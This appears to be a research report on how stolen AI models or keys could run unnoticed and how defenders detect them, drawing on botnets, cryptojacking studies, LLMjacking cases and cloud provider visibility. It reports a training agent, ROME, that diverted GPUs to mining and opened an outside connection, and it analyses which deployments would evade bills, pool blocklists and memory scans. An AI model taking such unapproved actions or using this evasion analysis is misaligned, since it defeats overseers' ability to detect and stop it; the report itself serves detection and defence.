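- A trap, or honeypot, is a machine that defenders expose on purpose. It has no legitimate visitors, so anything that connects is worth examining, and malware that infects it provides a sample.

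These methods work, but stopping a botnet usually takes years. The sizes in the table come from the US Justice Department and the FBI, and the start dates for Emotet and Raptor Train come from security researchers.

| Botnet | Size | Active from | What ended or interrupted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | 1.6 million computers infected between April 2020 and January 2021 | 2014 | Police in several countries took over its servers in January 2021. It returned that November. |
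| 911 S5 | Windows computers with over 19 million internet addresses | 2014 | The operator closed it in July 2022 and later revived it under another name. Police arrested the alleged operator in May 2024. |
| Raptor Train | About 260,000 routers, cameras and storage devices in June 2024 | 2020 | The FBI took over its control servers and disabled the malware in September 2024. |
| Rapper Bot | 65,000 to 95,000 devices, mainly routers and video recorders | 2021 | Investigators searched the alleged operator's home and took control in August 2025. |

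Defenders had known about some of these botnets for a long time. The security company Fortinet described Rapper Bot in August 2022, three years before the authorities stopped it. To shut down a botnet, police need a court order, either a server they can seize or an operator they can reach, and often help from several countries.

The botnets are far larger than 130 devices, but most of their machines couldn't hold any part of K3. Raptor Train and Rapper Bot consisted of routers, cameras and similar devices with very little memory. The Windows computers in Emotet and 911 S5 would have included some gaming machines and many office computers without a suitable graphics card.

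### Would a model botnet be easier to find?

Ordinary bots can sit idle for weeks and exchange a few bytes with their control server. A device that holds part of K3 has to keep its graphics memory full all the time and exchange data with its neighbours whenever the model works. Its owner may find that games no longer start. If the operator fills the chain with sessions, the device also uploads continuously, up to 216 GB a day on a 20 Mb/s connection, while most households mainly download. (Mining malware slows its victims' computers too, and often goes unnoticed for a long time.)

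The device's contents would also be better evidence than the traffic. An analyst who examined just one of the machines would find 12 GB of weights and the software for using them. The developer could compare these with its own file and recognise the model, which no utility or outside network observer can do. With 130 devices, there are many chances for this to happen. If each had a 1% chance per month of such an examination, the chance that at least one device gave the model away would be 73% per month. (The 1% is only an illustration.)

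On the other hand, a botnet that only runs a model doesn't attack anyone after infecting its machines, and attacks are what usually attract attention. Rapper Bot's operator, for example, sold attacks that flooded victims with two to three terabits per second, and the Justice Department counted over 370,000 of them in a few months. A model botnet is also very small, and its machines would be spread across many networks, so each internet provider might see just one or two of them. No home would receive more than about 12 GB of weights, which is smaller than many computer games.

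A botnet running the model would probably be harder to notice than one that attacks people, but easier to break and much easier to recognise once someone examined a machine. Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, estimated that a device stayed in Raptor Train for about 17 days on average. At that rate, a chain of 130 devices would lose one roughly every three hours, and each replacement would need another 12 GB of weights, which would take 80 minutes to upload at 20 Mb/s. Raptor Train could withstand such losses because its devices worked independently.

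A frontier model is therefore much more likely to run on one hijacked or rented server than on a botnet. An AI operator would have more use for a botnet's internet connections than for its memory. The 911 S5 botnet, for example, sold access to its victims' connections, which made its customers' traffic seem to come from ordinary homes. An agent could use the same kind of service, so tracing its activity to a household doesn't show that the model is running there.

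## How is cryptojacking detected, and how often is it missed?

Defenders usually detect cryptojacking through an unexpected bill, a connection to a known mining service or a known mining program, but they miss a lot of it. In one very large campaign that hijacked routers, about half the routers were still infected after 18 days, and several of the most profitable mining operations ran for four years or more. An unauthorized model on a hijacked cloud account would produce the same kind of bill, but it would not need to contact a mining service, and it could run on software that many companies use legitimately.

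### Why mining is the closest comparison

Cryptojackers run heavy computation for money on machines they don't own, and researchers have studied them for over a decade. A mining computer makes guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the first computer on the network to solve it earns new coins. Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and divides the reward. On average,

income = (miner's guesses per second / the whole network's guesses per second) × coins issued

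Every extra guess in cryptocurrency mining adds to a cryptojacker's expected earnings, so the cryptojacker has a reason to use every processor on every machine around the clock. But running an AI model is useful only when its agents have work to do.

Criminals mostly mine Monero. Its puzzle suits ordinary processors, while special-purpose chips have made Bitcoin mining on ordinary computers unprofitable, and its payments are hard to trace. Cryptojacking takes three main forms:

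- Browser mining runs inside a web page and stops when the visitor leaves.
- Mining malware runs on an infected computer or server until someone removes it.
- Cloud mining uses a stolen account to rent new machines, and the victim gets the bill.

Cloud cryptojacking is the type most relevant to an unauthorized frontier AI deployment, because a thief with the right cloud account can order accelerators. Few infected computers could hold a frontier model, and a browser tab can't.

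Mining starts faster than a large model could. Rosenblatt, writing for Google Cloud, reports that attackers sometimes downloaded mining software within 22 seconds of breaking into a cloud machine. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes attackers installing miners about 48 hours after the public disclosure of a software flaw. A mining program is a few megabytes, while Kimi K3's weights take three and a half hours to download at 1 Gb/s, so a defender has more time to notice a much larger transfer.

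### How much did antivirus programs miss?

Victims can report only the mining they notice. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, measured some of the rest. They collected about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, of which 1.2 million were mining programs or their helpers. They extracted the wallets, the accounts that receive the coins, from the mining programs and grouped programs that shared a wallet or other infrastructure into campaigns. They then looked up the payments to each wallet, which many mining pools publish.

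The researchers could trace 2,235 Monero campaigns, which had earned about 741,000 coins, or 4.37% of all Monero in circulation. They valued the coins at $58 million, though the true sum depends on when the criminals sold.

This is probably an underestimate. The study counted a program only if at least ten antivirus products flagged it or it shared a wallet with known malware. It also left out browser mining and income from a popular pool that doesn't publish payments, where the researchers found nearly 5,000 accounts. Some of the money may have come from criminals mining on their own computers, though the researchers think this is unlikely.

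About 99% of campaigns earned less than 100 coins each (roughly $8,000 at the study's average price), while the ten largest earned 60% of the total. The largest had earned about $20 million in under three years and was still running in April 2019. Of the 15 campaigns that earned over 10,000 coins, eight had lasted about four years, whereas 63% of all campaigns lasted less than a year. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil conclude that antivirus companies had not dealt with the problem properly.

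One of the ten largest campaigns earned about $2 million with only six known program files. Either those six files infected a great many computers, or the campaign used other files that antivirus products never flagged.

A mining campaign can last four years even if no single machine stays hijacked that long, because the operator can replace the machines that victims clean. This is easy for a miner, who can use almost any computer. But an operator who loses a server running K3 has to find another with enough accelerators and load 1.56 TB onto it.

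This study depended on payment records published by mining pools. A running AI model doesn't earn coins from a pool, so it leaves no such records, and nobody could use this method to estimate the number of undetected deployments.

### The bill

Victims of cryptojacking may not be the first to notice it, even when the bill is large. SC Media's *USAID subjected to cryptojacking, documents reveal* describes an intrusion that cost the US Agency for International Development nearly $500,000 in charges from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Attackers guessed the password of an administrator account in a test environment and used it to create another account for mining. Microsoft, not the agency, discovered the attack. Microsoft has also seen cryptojacking attacks in which victims ran up more than $300,000 in computing fees.

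At November's median on-demand price, the $500,000 that USAID lost would rent the single rack for about a month or the single server for about nine months. A thief could therefore run a frontier model for that long while causing a loss of the same size.

How quickly a victim notices depends mainly on whether someone has set a spending alert. Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) recommends automatic alerts for high resource use. These should work as well against a hijacked model server as against a miner, because they are triggered by the amount of use, whatever the program. A small company that checked its spending would notice one accelerator server at $9.32 per chip-hour, or about $1,800 a day, but a company that already spends millions a month on AI might not.

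If the operator rents the machines under its own account, the bill isn't a clue, because the operator expects it and pays it without complaint.

### High processor load

Mining often makes an office computer or web server run at full capacity all night, which is suspicious. Microsoft's *Azure Security Center exposes crypto miner campaign* lists processor use among the signs of mining, along with program names and telltale text in the commands that start the programs.

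Checking processor load alone misses some miners and flags many machines doing legitimate work. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found malware that mines only when the computer is otherwise idle, so that the owner won't notice a slowdown. Legitimate work can also keep a processor busy for days. The security company Vectra AI has an alert that triggers when someone creates powerful cloud machines. Its description of the alert, *Azure Cryptomining*, lists AI model training as one legitimate reason to create them.

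A stolen model would be even harder to identify by load, because it would run on accelerators, which people normally try to keep busy. A program that monitors only CPUs could miss most of the model's work.

A steady load doesn't indicate mining either, since agents working around the clock also produce one. A model with a light workload would look like any other lightly used AI service.

Researchers have also tried physical measurements. *CryptoGuard* (2025), a paper on a mining detector for Linux cloud machines, cites earlier work on detecting GPU mining by the magnetic signals the chips give off. The method requires a sensor near the hardware, so only the owner of the machines could use it.

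### Connections to known pools

A miner in a pool has to keep sending it results and receiving new work. Defenders keep lists of pool addresses, so they can flag a connection without knowing anything else about the machine. Few legitimate office programs need to contact a mining pool, so false alarms are low.

The lists work less well against the largest operations. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found that only 1.1% of Monero campaigns used an alternative address that hid the pool's usual name, but 4 of the 15 largest did. Three of the 15 also sent their results through an intermediary. Microsoft has reported a growing number of attackers who don't contact public pools directly. A defender who relies on a list will therefore catch many small miners and may overestimate how well the list works.

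Internet providers can look for patterns across many customers instead. Booij (2019) argues that providers could detect hijacked routers from flow records. These records show which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much, but not the content. The method still relies on knowledge of earlier attacks.

Pools can also ban a wallet. In September 2018, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the wallets of the largest campaign to the main pools, and the following month one pool banned two of them. Mining results for those two wallets had come from 5,352 and 8,099 internet addresses. The operator moved to another pool, but the campaign's income fell considerably, partly because Monero changed its puzzle that month. Other pools refused to ban wallets found in malware.

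Monero's changes to its puzzle may have disrupted criminal mining more than the bans did, although they were meant to keep out special-purpose chips. Each change forced miners to update their software, and many criminals couldn't or didn't update their hijacked machines. Only 27.6% of the campaigns in the study were active after the change in April 2018, 10.7% after the one in October and 3.5% after the one in March 2019. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil attribute most of the decline to the changes. That probably overstates the effect, because campaigns that had ended before April 2018 are counted as if that month's change had stopped them, and the 3.5% figure is based on only about a month of data after the March change. Hijacked machines often kept mining with the old puzzle, which used the victims' electricity without earning the criminals anything.

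None of this would work against a self-contained model, because it doesn't have to contact a mining pool and nobody outside can stop it by changing a shared rule.

### Known code, on disk and in memory

Antivirus programs compare files with patterns from known malware. Many cryptojackers are easier to detect this way because they use the same free mining programs as legitimate miners. Most antivirus products flag these programs, even though they are legal, because they are usually unwelcome on office computers.

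Defenders can't treat AI software in the same way. A new copy of vLLM on a server may signal trouble in an organisation that doesn't use AI, but an alert for every copy would be useless in one that does. The model's weights are much better evidence, and a defender could recognise them reliably with a fingerprint from the developer. If the model is unreleased, only the developer or the thief could supply that fingerprint.

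A cloud provider can also search the memory of a customer's rented computer for miners from outside. Customers often rent virtual machines, which share physical hardware under a control program called a hypervisor. The hypervisor can read a virtual machine's memory and compare it with patterns from known miners. Malware inside the virtual machine can't switch off this scan the way it can switch off an antivirus program running there.

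The scan still needs a known pattern, which for a stolen model would again have to be a piece of the weights or of the developer's private software. Most of the weights would be in the accelerators' own memory, so a scan of ordinary memory could miss them.

### Unusual account behaviour and repeated attacks

In a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, attackers used stolen login details with administrator-like powers to mine cryptocurrency in several customers' accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* reports that the miners were running within ten minutes of the first access. The attackers created 14 groups of machines, each set to start with 20 machines and grow to as many as 999, and configured the mining program to use every processor core.

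AWS's security service raised alerts about connections to known mining addresses. It also flagged the stolen login details because someone was using them from an unusual network and location to give commands that were unusual for those accounts. If the customer had turned on closer monitoring, the service could also detect the mining program itself.

AWS calls this approach highly effective, but it sells the service. The post doesn't give the number of victims, the time from the first miner to the first alert, or the number of accounts the service missed. The attackers' mining package had over 100,000 downloads from a public library. One machine can download a package many times, so the download count doesn't show how many machines were mining, but it suggests the campaign wasn't small.

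Two of the three alerts depend on mining. The alert about unusual logins would work just as well if the thief were starting an AI model, because it concerns the stolen account and can come before any heavy computation.

The attackers also tried to start machines with GPUs. The most powerful type that AWS names has eight older chips with 320 GB of memory in total, about a fifth of the size of K3's weights. Running K3 would therefore require a much more conspicuous order.

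AWS engineers first identified the campaign when they noticed similar techniques in several customers' accounts. Miners earn more with each additional victim, so they tend to repeat an attack that works. An AI operator who needs only one server could stop after the first success, and the provider would then have no such pattern to find.

Some attackers also take over many small accounts. Microsoft describes campaigns that hijack student and pay-as-you-go accounts to run short-lived machines, which look so much like normal cloud use that they often escape basic detection. Mining can easily be split up this way because it needs no fast connection between machines, but a frontier model is poorly suited to it, since even K3 needs eight of the newest accelerators working closely together.

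### How long hijacked routers stayed infected

Bijmans's 2019 thesis on cryptojacking, *Inadvertently Making Cybercriminals Rich*, has the best figures on how long infections last. From July 2018, attackers exploited a flaw in one widely used brand of router to take over the devices and insert mining code into web pages that passed through them. The manufacturer had fixed the flaw in April, but many owners hadn't installed the update.

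Infected routers displayed a page containing the mining code to anyone who contacted them, so Bijmans could find infections in a company's regular scans of the whole internet. He checked the scan records twice a week for about nine months and found 1.4 million infected routers, around 70% of the brand's devices, with a peak of about 460,000 infected at one time.

Half the infections ended within 18 days, but 30% lasted more than 50. If half the remaining infections had kept ending every 18 days, only about 15% would have lasted that long. So some owners cleaned their routers fairly quickly, while others probably never checked theirs.

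The scans recorded internet addresses, not individual devices. A router whose address changed during an infection would count as two infected routers, each with a shorter infection. The total may therefore be too high and the durations too short.

Anyone who scanned the internet could see these infections, so the main obstacle to ending them was getting the routers' owners to learn of the problem and act. In late January 2019, the number of infected routers fell from 440,254 to 67,934 in three days, and Bijmans found no evidence of a coordinated clean-up that could explain the drop.

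An AI server is less likely to be neglected this way, because it rents for about $54,000 a month at the median on-demand price and somebody normally wants to use it. But a model server doesn't need to expose anything to the public, so a scan like this one wouldn't find it unless the operator made a mistake.

### Mining on machines meant for AI

Criminals have already hijacked machine-learning clusters, which attract cryptocurrency miners because they have so much computing power. Microsoft found "tens" of hijacked clusters mining cryptocurrency, according to a press report reproduced on cur.at. The clusters ran Kubeflow, a free system for managing machine-learning work, and their owners had configured them badly. Many of them ran the same kind of ready-made software package from a public library, which again gave Microsoft a pattern to look for.

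In one case, an AI agent started mining during its own training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on the coding agent ROME, describes the incident, which took place on Alibaba Cloud servers. The researchers were using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Early one morning, the cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled mining.

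The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code. They could see in the logs that the agent's commands had caused it. The agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining, and in one instance it had opened a connection that could have allowed remote access from outside.

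None of the tasks required this. The researchers call it a side effect of the training, but they don't say where the agent got the idea or who would have received the coins. They also don't report how many GPUs were mining or for how long, so the case provides no dwell time.

The firewall flagged the agent's traffic before anyone noticed the missing computing power. The researchers write that the first signal came from security monitoring and "not from training curves". If the agent had used the same GPUs to run an extra copy of a model without making outside connections, the firewall would have had no mining traffic to detect. The team's training records would still have been useful, but someone would have needed another reason to examine them.

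### Why the counts can mislead

Nearly all figures on cryptojacking describe cases that someone found. For example, if attackers started 100 mines and defenders found only 60, after about ten days each, the records would show a dwell time of about ten days and omit the 40 mines still running. Bijmans largely avoided this problem by using scans of the whole internet, though he could find only the routers that displayed mining code he recognised.

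Earlier studies that examined only the million most popular websites overestimated how common browser mining was, because the rate was significantly higher among popular sites. Bijmans' team visited 49 million websites, about a fifth of the internet, and found mining code on 0.011% of them, or roughly 5,400 sites.

Figures for the cloud vary even more. Google Cloud reported in 2021 that attackers had used 86% of 50 recently compromised cloud machines for mining. Enzoic's *Google Threat Horizon Analysis* puts mining at about 60% of attackers' actions in the cases Google examined for the first half of 2024. Google Cloud's 2026 report has no separate category for mining in its breakdown of cloud breaches from the second half of 2025, and puts data theft at 73%.

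The same report describes new miners from those months, so mining hadn't disappeared. The breakdown comes from cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. An organisation is more likely to call in Mandiant over stolen customer data than over a few mining machines, which it can delete itself. The 2021 figure probably has the opposite bias, because mining is one of the easiest kinds of misuse for a cloud provider to notice.

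Intruders who cause no obvious disruption can stay much longer than a typical router infection lasts. Google Cloud describes an Iran-linked group that kept its access to one organisation for over two years and took nearly a terabyte of data, more than half the size of K3's weights. Another group, linked to China, went undetected for at least 18 months. Someone capable of stealing a frontier model is probably more like these groups than like a typical cryptojacker, but running a model on the victim's accelerators would add much more to the victim's bill than quiet data theft does.

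## How quickly is stolen AI usage noticed?

In the best-documented cases of 2026, victims took between two days and three weeks to notice stolen AI usage, depending mainly on how much AI they normally used. A research organisation that runs very large AI experiments overlooked about $29,000 a day in stolen usage for three weeks. A firm of three developers that usually spent $6 a day caught a somewhat larger theft within about two days. In both cases, the company that ran the model received every request. If a thief ran stolen weights on its own hardware, no outside company would receive the requests.

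### What the thief takes

A thief can use a commercial AI model without having its weights or any accelerators. Each customer gets an API key, a long password that the customer's programs send with each request, and the provider charges the key's owner. Anyone who copies the key can also send requests. Criminals also steal session tokens, which keep a person logged in after they enter a password.

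Security companies call this LLMjacking or token jacking. Sysdig, the company that coined the first term, dates the earliest documented attacks to mid-2024.

### METR's three weeks

The most detailed account comes from a victim, the AI evaluator METR (2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine protected by a login. A fault in an AI-written app silently switched the login off, which left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the machine, took the key to METR's account for public models and used the key for three weeks.

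The stolen usage was worth about $600,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that METR didn't lose that much in cash, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free. Still, at umans.ai's prices for Kimi K3, $28,600 a day would keep about 200 agents working, four-fifths of the number the single rack can run. A more expensive model would have supported fewer agents.

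METR gives three reasons for not noticing:

- Its staff routinely use huge numbers of tokens. Testing unreleased models had also accustomed them to odd error messages, including false warnings that they had reached a usage limit.
- Its internal dashboard didn't show all users when the provider was turning requests away for exceeding a limit.
- It wasn't paying. No budget ran out, and there was no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

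The first reason applies to any heavy user, while better tools or a bill would have removed the other two. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys, and tried to remove alerts that were only noise.

METR discovered the theft when it realised that the increase in usage wasn't part of any evaluation. It then cut off the researcher's access, replaced the keys and told the AI company. METR apparently noticed before the company did, although the company had been answering the thief's requests for three weeks.

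METR studies unauthorized AI deployments. An ordinary company with the same volume of use might have noticed the stolen usage sooner, but only because it would have received a monthly bill.

### From $180 a month to $82,000 in two days

Three developers in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that someone used their API key on 11 and 12 February 2026 to run up an $82,314.44 bill for Google's Gemini models. The developers then deleted their keys and turned off access to Gemini. Maruccia doesn't report what alerted them.

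| | METR | Firm in Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stolen usage | about $600,000 | $82,314 |
| Duration | three weeks | two days |
| Stolen usage per day | about $28,600 | about $41,200 |
| Normal usage per day | very large, but not published | about $6 |

The thief took about 44% more per day from the firm than from METR, far too little to explain a tenfold difference in how long the thefts lasted. The victims' ordinary usage differed much more. At the firm, two days of stolen usage cost as much as 38 years of ordinary bills.

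The firm noticed the usage within two days but was still charged for it. Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their own keys, and Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reported in early March that the developers had received no reduction.

One of the developers argued that providers should halt charges at abnormal levels until the customer confirms them. A reader of Maruccia's article objected that a prototype going live can cause a similar jump in spending. That is a fair objection for a tenfold jump, but spending in this case rose nearly 7,000-fold. If the provider had paused the account at 100 times its normal daily spending, and the thief spent at a steady rate, the theft would have ended after around 20 minutes and about $600. The same rule would probably never have triggered at METR.

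### How normal usage hides a theft

The increase that a victim can see is

apparent increase = (normal usage + stolen usage) / normal usage

The table applies this to the firm in Mexico and to an imaginary company that normally spends $30,000 a day on AI. It also covers a case in which a thief uses the victim's cloud account to rent accelerators for a stolen model, at November's median on-demand price of $9.32 per chip-hour.

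| Unauthorized use | Cost per day | Firm that spends $6 a day | Company that spends $30,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single server | $1,800 | 300 times normal | 1.06 times normal |
| Single rack | $16,100 | 2,700 times | 1.5 times |
| Usage stolen from METR | $28,600 | 4,800 times | 2.0 times |
| Usage stolen from the Mexican firm | $41,200 | 6,900 times | 2.4 times |

Whether a doubling stands out depends on how much usage varies from day to day. Suppose the larger company's daily spending has a standard deviation of $15,000. A theft as large as METR's adds 1.9 standard deviations, and if the variation follows a bell curve, ordinary days reach that level about once a month. Averaging over a week makes the theft much easier to notice, because the standard deviation of the weekly average is about $5,700 and the theft adds five of those.

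That calculation assumes that busy days come at random. In an organisation like METR, one large experiment can keep usage high for a week or more, so the weekly average also rises when nothing has been stolen. Any threshold is then either too high to catch the theft or so low that it produces constant false alarms. Comparing usage with a list of approved experiments avoids this problem, but somebody has to keep the list up to date and link each key to a project.

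### The market for stolen access

Many thieves sell the AI access they steal. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes resellers called transfer stations, which collect keys and use them to forward customers' requests. Many of the customers are developers looking for cheap access. Kirk (2026), writing for the identity company Okta in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found discounts of 70% to 90%, and Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports 40% to 60% at a site that offered models from over 30 providers.

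Resale makes a theft fast and conspicuous. Resellers earn money from every request and may lose access to the key at any time, so they have little reason to limit their usage. Unit 42 has seen resellers start using exposed credentials within minutes and run up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. It also reports that transfer stations can send tens of millions of requests a day, costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. At that rate, losses reach $1 million in a few days, so a huge bill doesn't prove that the theft went unnoticed for long.

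Stolen credentials are plentiful. In August 2026, criminals released data they had collected from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Kirk examined the data and found thousands of still-valid session tokens for major technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys.

The typical victim's loss is unknown. Kirk mentions one bill of $25,000 and another of nearly $1 million. The larger bill may well be from the same case as Unit 42's, since the amount and the description match. Neither source gives a median loss or the number of victims, and both companies sell protection against the problem.

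Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that Google's incident responders handled. Two articles report figures from that research. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports charges above $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports losses of up to $1m for some businesses. Companies call in incident responders for their worst thefts, so these figures describe bad cases. Sysdig's 2024 research also gave a figure of $100,000 a day, which CyberInsider presented as a potential cost to victims. Adding up such numbers risks counting some cases twice and including losses that never happened.

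### Can the provider notice first?

In October 2026, an intruder used a key from an inactive account to get into test workspaces at Comet, a company that makes software for evaluating AI applications, and took 29 keys. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* that Comet learned of the intrusion from an AI provider that had seen unusual activity. The intrusion lasted from 24 to 26 October, so the discovery was probably much quicker than METR's.

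A provider can see the address each request comes from, the software that sent it, the model requested and the number of tokens. Unit 42 used such records to link large numbers of malicious requests to resellers' servers. If a customer's requests have always come from one office and suddenly arrive from a known reseller's server, the provider has good evidence of theft even if the volume is normal. Checking where requests came from could have helped in a case like METR's, where volume was a poor clue.

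Only the provider can detect some kinds of abuse. Resellers also open accounts under false identities to collect free trial credits, which leaves no customer to notice an unexpected bill. Kirk describes an AI video company that recorded over 105,000 sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses in a month, or about 420 per address. A provider could spot this immediately by counting attempts per address.

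Customers can make a stolen key less useful by capping its spending and restricting it to their own network addresses. Unit 42 found that many providers set no spending limit by default and bill at the end of a cycle, so a victim may learn of the theft only from the bill. A thief who controls an administrator's account can also remove limits and switch off alerts, so warnings are more reliable if they go to someone outside that account, such as the finance department or the provider.

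### An agent built to use other people's models

An open model server is easier to misuse than a stolen key because it may not require a key. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy server that received its first probes about an hour after it went online. In the last week of a month-long test, the decoy recorded 175 active attempts to hijack the model.

In October 2026, Symantec published the case of an AI agent that looked for exposed models and was meant to mine cryptocurrency. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the agent's operators sent it their complete instructions, apparently believing that a real model would follow them. The instructions told the model to find targets, break into them, steal data and install mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models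 for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) notes that the decoy didn't run any of the attackers' tools. The evidence that the agent carried out attacks on its own is therefore more limited than headlines suggested.

Markovic reports that the mining program arrived separately, a day later and from a different address, in a request to decode a command. The decoy didn't run that either. So the research shows what the operators wanted a model to do unsupervised, but not whether any model completed an attack or how many steps one could complete before getting stuck. People had written the instructions and built the tools, and Symantec found none of the individual techniques new.

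Other reports make it likely that such tools are in real use. In June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports findings from the security company Bitsight about a similar tool, sold on criminal forums, that runs on stolen keys. Microsoft (2026) describes attackers who broke into the software that companies use to connect and run AI models, targeted keys for AI providers, and installed a miner.

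The owner of a hijacked server pays for electricity or rent whether or not anyone misuses it, so the bill may not look unusual. The owner might notice slower answers or busier accelerators, but the requests are much better evidence. An intruder has to send instructions to the model, and an owner who keeps logs can read them, as Symantec did.

### What carries over to stolen weights

Normal usage has the same effect if the thief runs the stolen model on a victim's cloud account. A server that adds only 6% to the bill might still attract attention at a company that buys all its AI through an API, because such a company has no reason to rent accelerators and the server would appear as a new kind of charge. It would not be a new kind of charge for a company that already rents accelerators.

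An AI provider can read the requests a thief makes with a stolen key and cancel the key, though a reseller with many keys can switch to another. Once a stolen model's weights run on someone else's machines, its developer can't read the requests or shut off access.

METR's three-week figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long stolen weights could run unnoticed. Two organisations had records of that theft, one of them could end it at once, and the thief was using about $29,000 worth of AI a day. A less conspicuous deployment on the operator's own hardware could plausibly last much longer.

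Stolen keys could also replace stolen weights for some purposes. METR holds some keys for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards, which are the main things a thief would otherwise need the weights to get. It controls those keys more tightly and believes nobody took them in March. In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to frontier models. If they had obtained such a key, they could have used an unreleased model without any hardware of their own until METR or the model's developer noticed.

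## What can a cloud provider see of a customer's workload?

A cloud provider knows who pays for an account, which machines the customer rents and when they are on. It can usually also measure how much data goes in and out. From this it can tell whether a customer has the hardware for a frontier model, and often whether the machines are doing AI work. To find out which model is running, the provider would generally have to read the customer's files or memory, which contracts, privacy law and newer chips all limit. Even a very accurate test for unauthorized deployments would mostly flag innocent customers, because so many people rent accelerators for ordinary reasons.

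### From the invoice to the disk

Any provider that charges for its machines has a name, an email address and a payment method on file. These details help an investigator later, but they don't show what the workload is, and if the account was hijacked, they belong to the victim.

Every provider also bills by machine type and hours, so it records both. These records are most useful for ruling customers out. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 TB, so an account that has never rented more than four B300s at once (1,152 GB of memory in total) can't be running it at a normal speed. The records also give a rough idea of the job, because a large training run needs many linked servers working together for weeks, while one server is enough for inference. Small training jobs and inference look much the same on an invoice.

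Providers need some network flow records to run and bill their networks, though many keep detailed ones only briefly or at the customer's request. A download the size of K3 is ordinary for customers who rent accelerators, so the records are much more useful when someone else supplies an address than when the provider searches its own traffic. If a developer reports that a terabyte went from its network to a particular address on a particular night, the provider that owns the address can look up the customer.

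Accelerators measure their own power, temperature, memory use and activity, and these readings are called telemetry. How much of it the provider gets depends on the service:

- If the provider runs the serving software for the customer, it can see nearly everything.
- On a rented virtual machine, the customer's operating system usually controls the accelerators directly, so the provider may get detailed readings only if the customer installs a monitoring program.
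- If the customer rents a whole physical server, the provider normally keeps a separate management controller, which reports power and temperature whatever software is running.

Nvidia's standard tool reports "GPU utilization", the most familiar reading, as the share of time in which the chip is running anything at all. A server with one agent can therefore show nearly the same figure as a server with a full load.

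Only the memory and the disk contain the model itself. The provider's hypervisor can read a virtual machine's ordinary memory, as it does when scanning for mining software, and the provider's storage system holds the customer's files. If the customer has encrypted those files, the provider can't read their contents without the key.

| Layer | What it can show about a model | Does the provider have it? |
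|---|---|---|
| Identity and billing | Nothing directly | Always |
| Machine types and hours | The largest model that would fit | Always |
| Network flows | A large transfer, and contact with known addresses | Usually, in varying detail |
| Accelerator telemetry | Whether the chips are busy, and perhaps the kind of work | Depends on the service |
| Memory and disk | The weights | Within reach, but restricted |

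### What limits the provider's view

In their standard contracts, large providers typically promise not to access a customer's content except to run the service, enforce their own rules or comply with the law. They have a strong commercial reason to keep that promise, because banks, hospitals and rival AI companies store confidential data with them. A provider that searched every customer's disk for stolen weights would also be searching its rivals' weights.

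Privacy law also limits what providers can do. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a cloud company that handles personal data for a customer may generally do so only on the customer's instructions. A file of weights isn't obviously personal data, but the emails and documents stored beside it often are, and a provider scanning them can't tell which is which without opening the files. In the US, the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about customers' files and accounts, with some exceptions, including for emergencies.

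This makes some companies wary of reporting even what they notice. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in June. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, said companies needed "legal clarity" to do so.

Confidential computing is a technical barrier that stops a provider from searching a virtual machine's memory. The processor encrypts the memory with a key that the provider can't read, and recent Nvidia accelerators can extend the protection to the model and its data. Customers have good reasons to use it, such as running a valuable model on rented machines without having to trust the provider. AI developers want it to protect their own weights from theft. The provider would still know the account,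 the machines, the hours, the volume of traffic and the server's power use.

The same technology could also help a provider, because a protected machine can produce a signed statement of the software it started with, through a process called attestation. If a customer agreed to this, the provider could check that the machine runs approved software without having to read the customer's data. But only customers who want to prove what they are running will volunteer, and a provider that required attestation from everyone would have to keep a list of all acceptable AI software.

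### Can telemetry identify the kind of work?

Researchers have had some success at recognising programs from measurements of the hardware. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, recorded the power use of a rack of scientific computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran various benchmark programs. Their method could identify particular programs with precision and recall of up to 95%. (Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real cases the method finds.)

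*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), by Tang, Chen and colleagues, comes closer to this problem. It uses processor and GPU readings from thousands of jobs on a university cluster, each labelled with one of 26 types of neural network. The best standard methods identified the right type about 90% of the time. The types covered image recognition, language and chemistry models, which do rather different kinds of computation.

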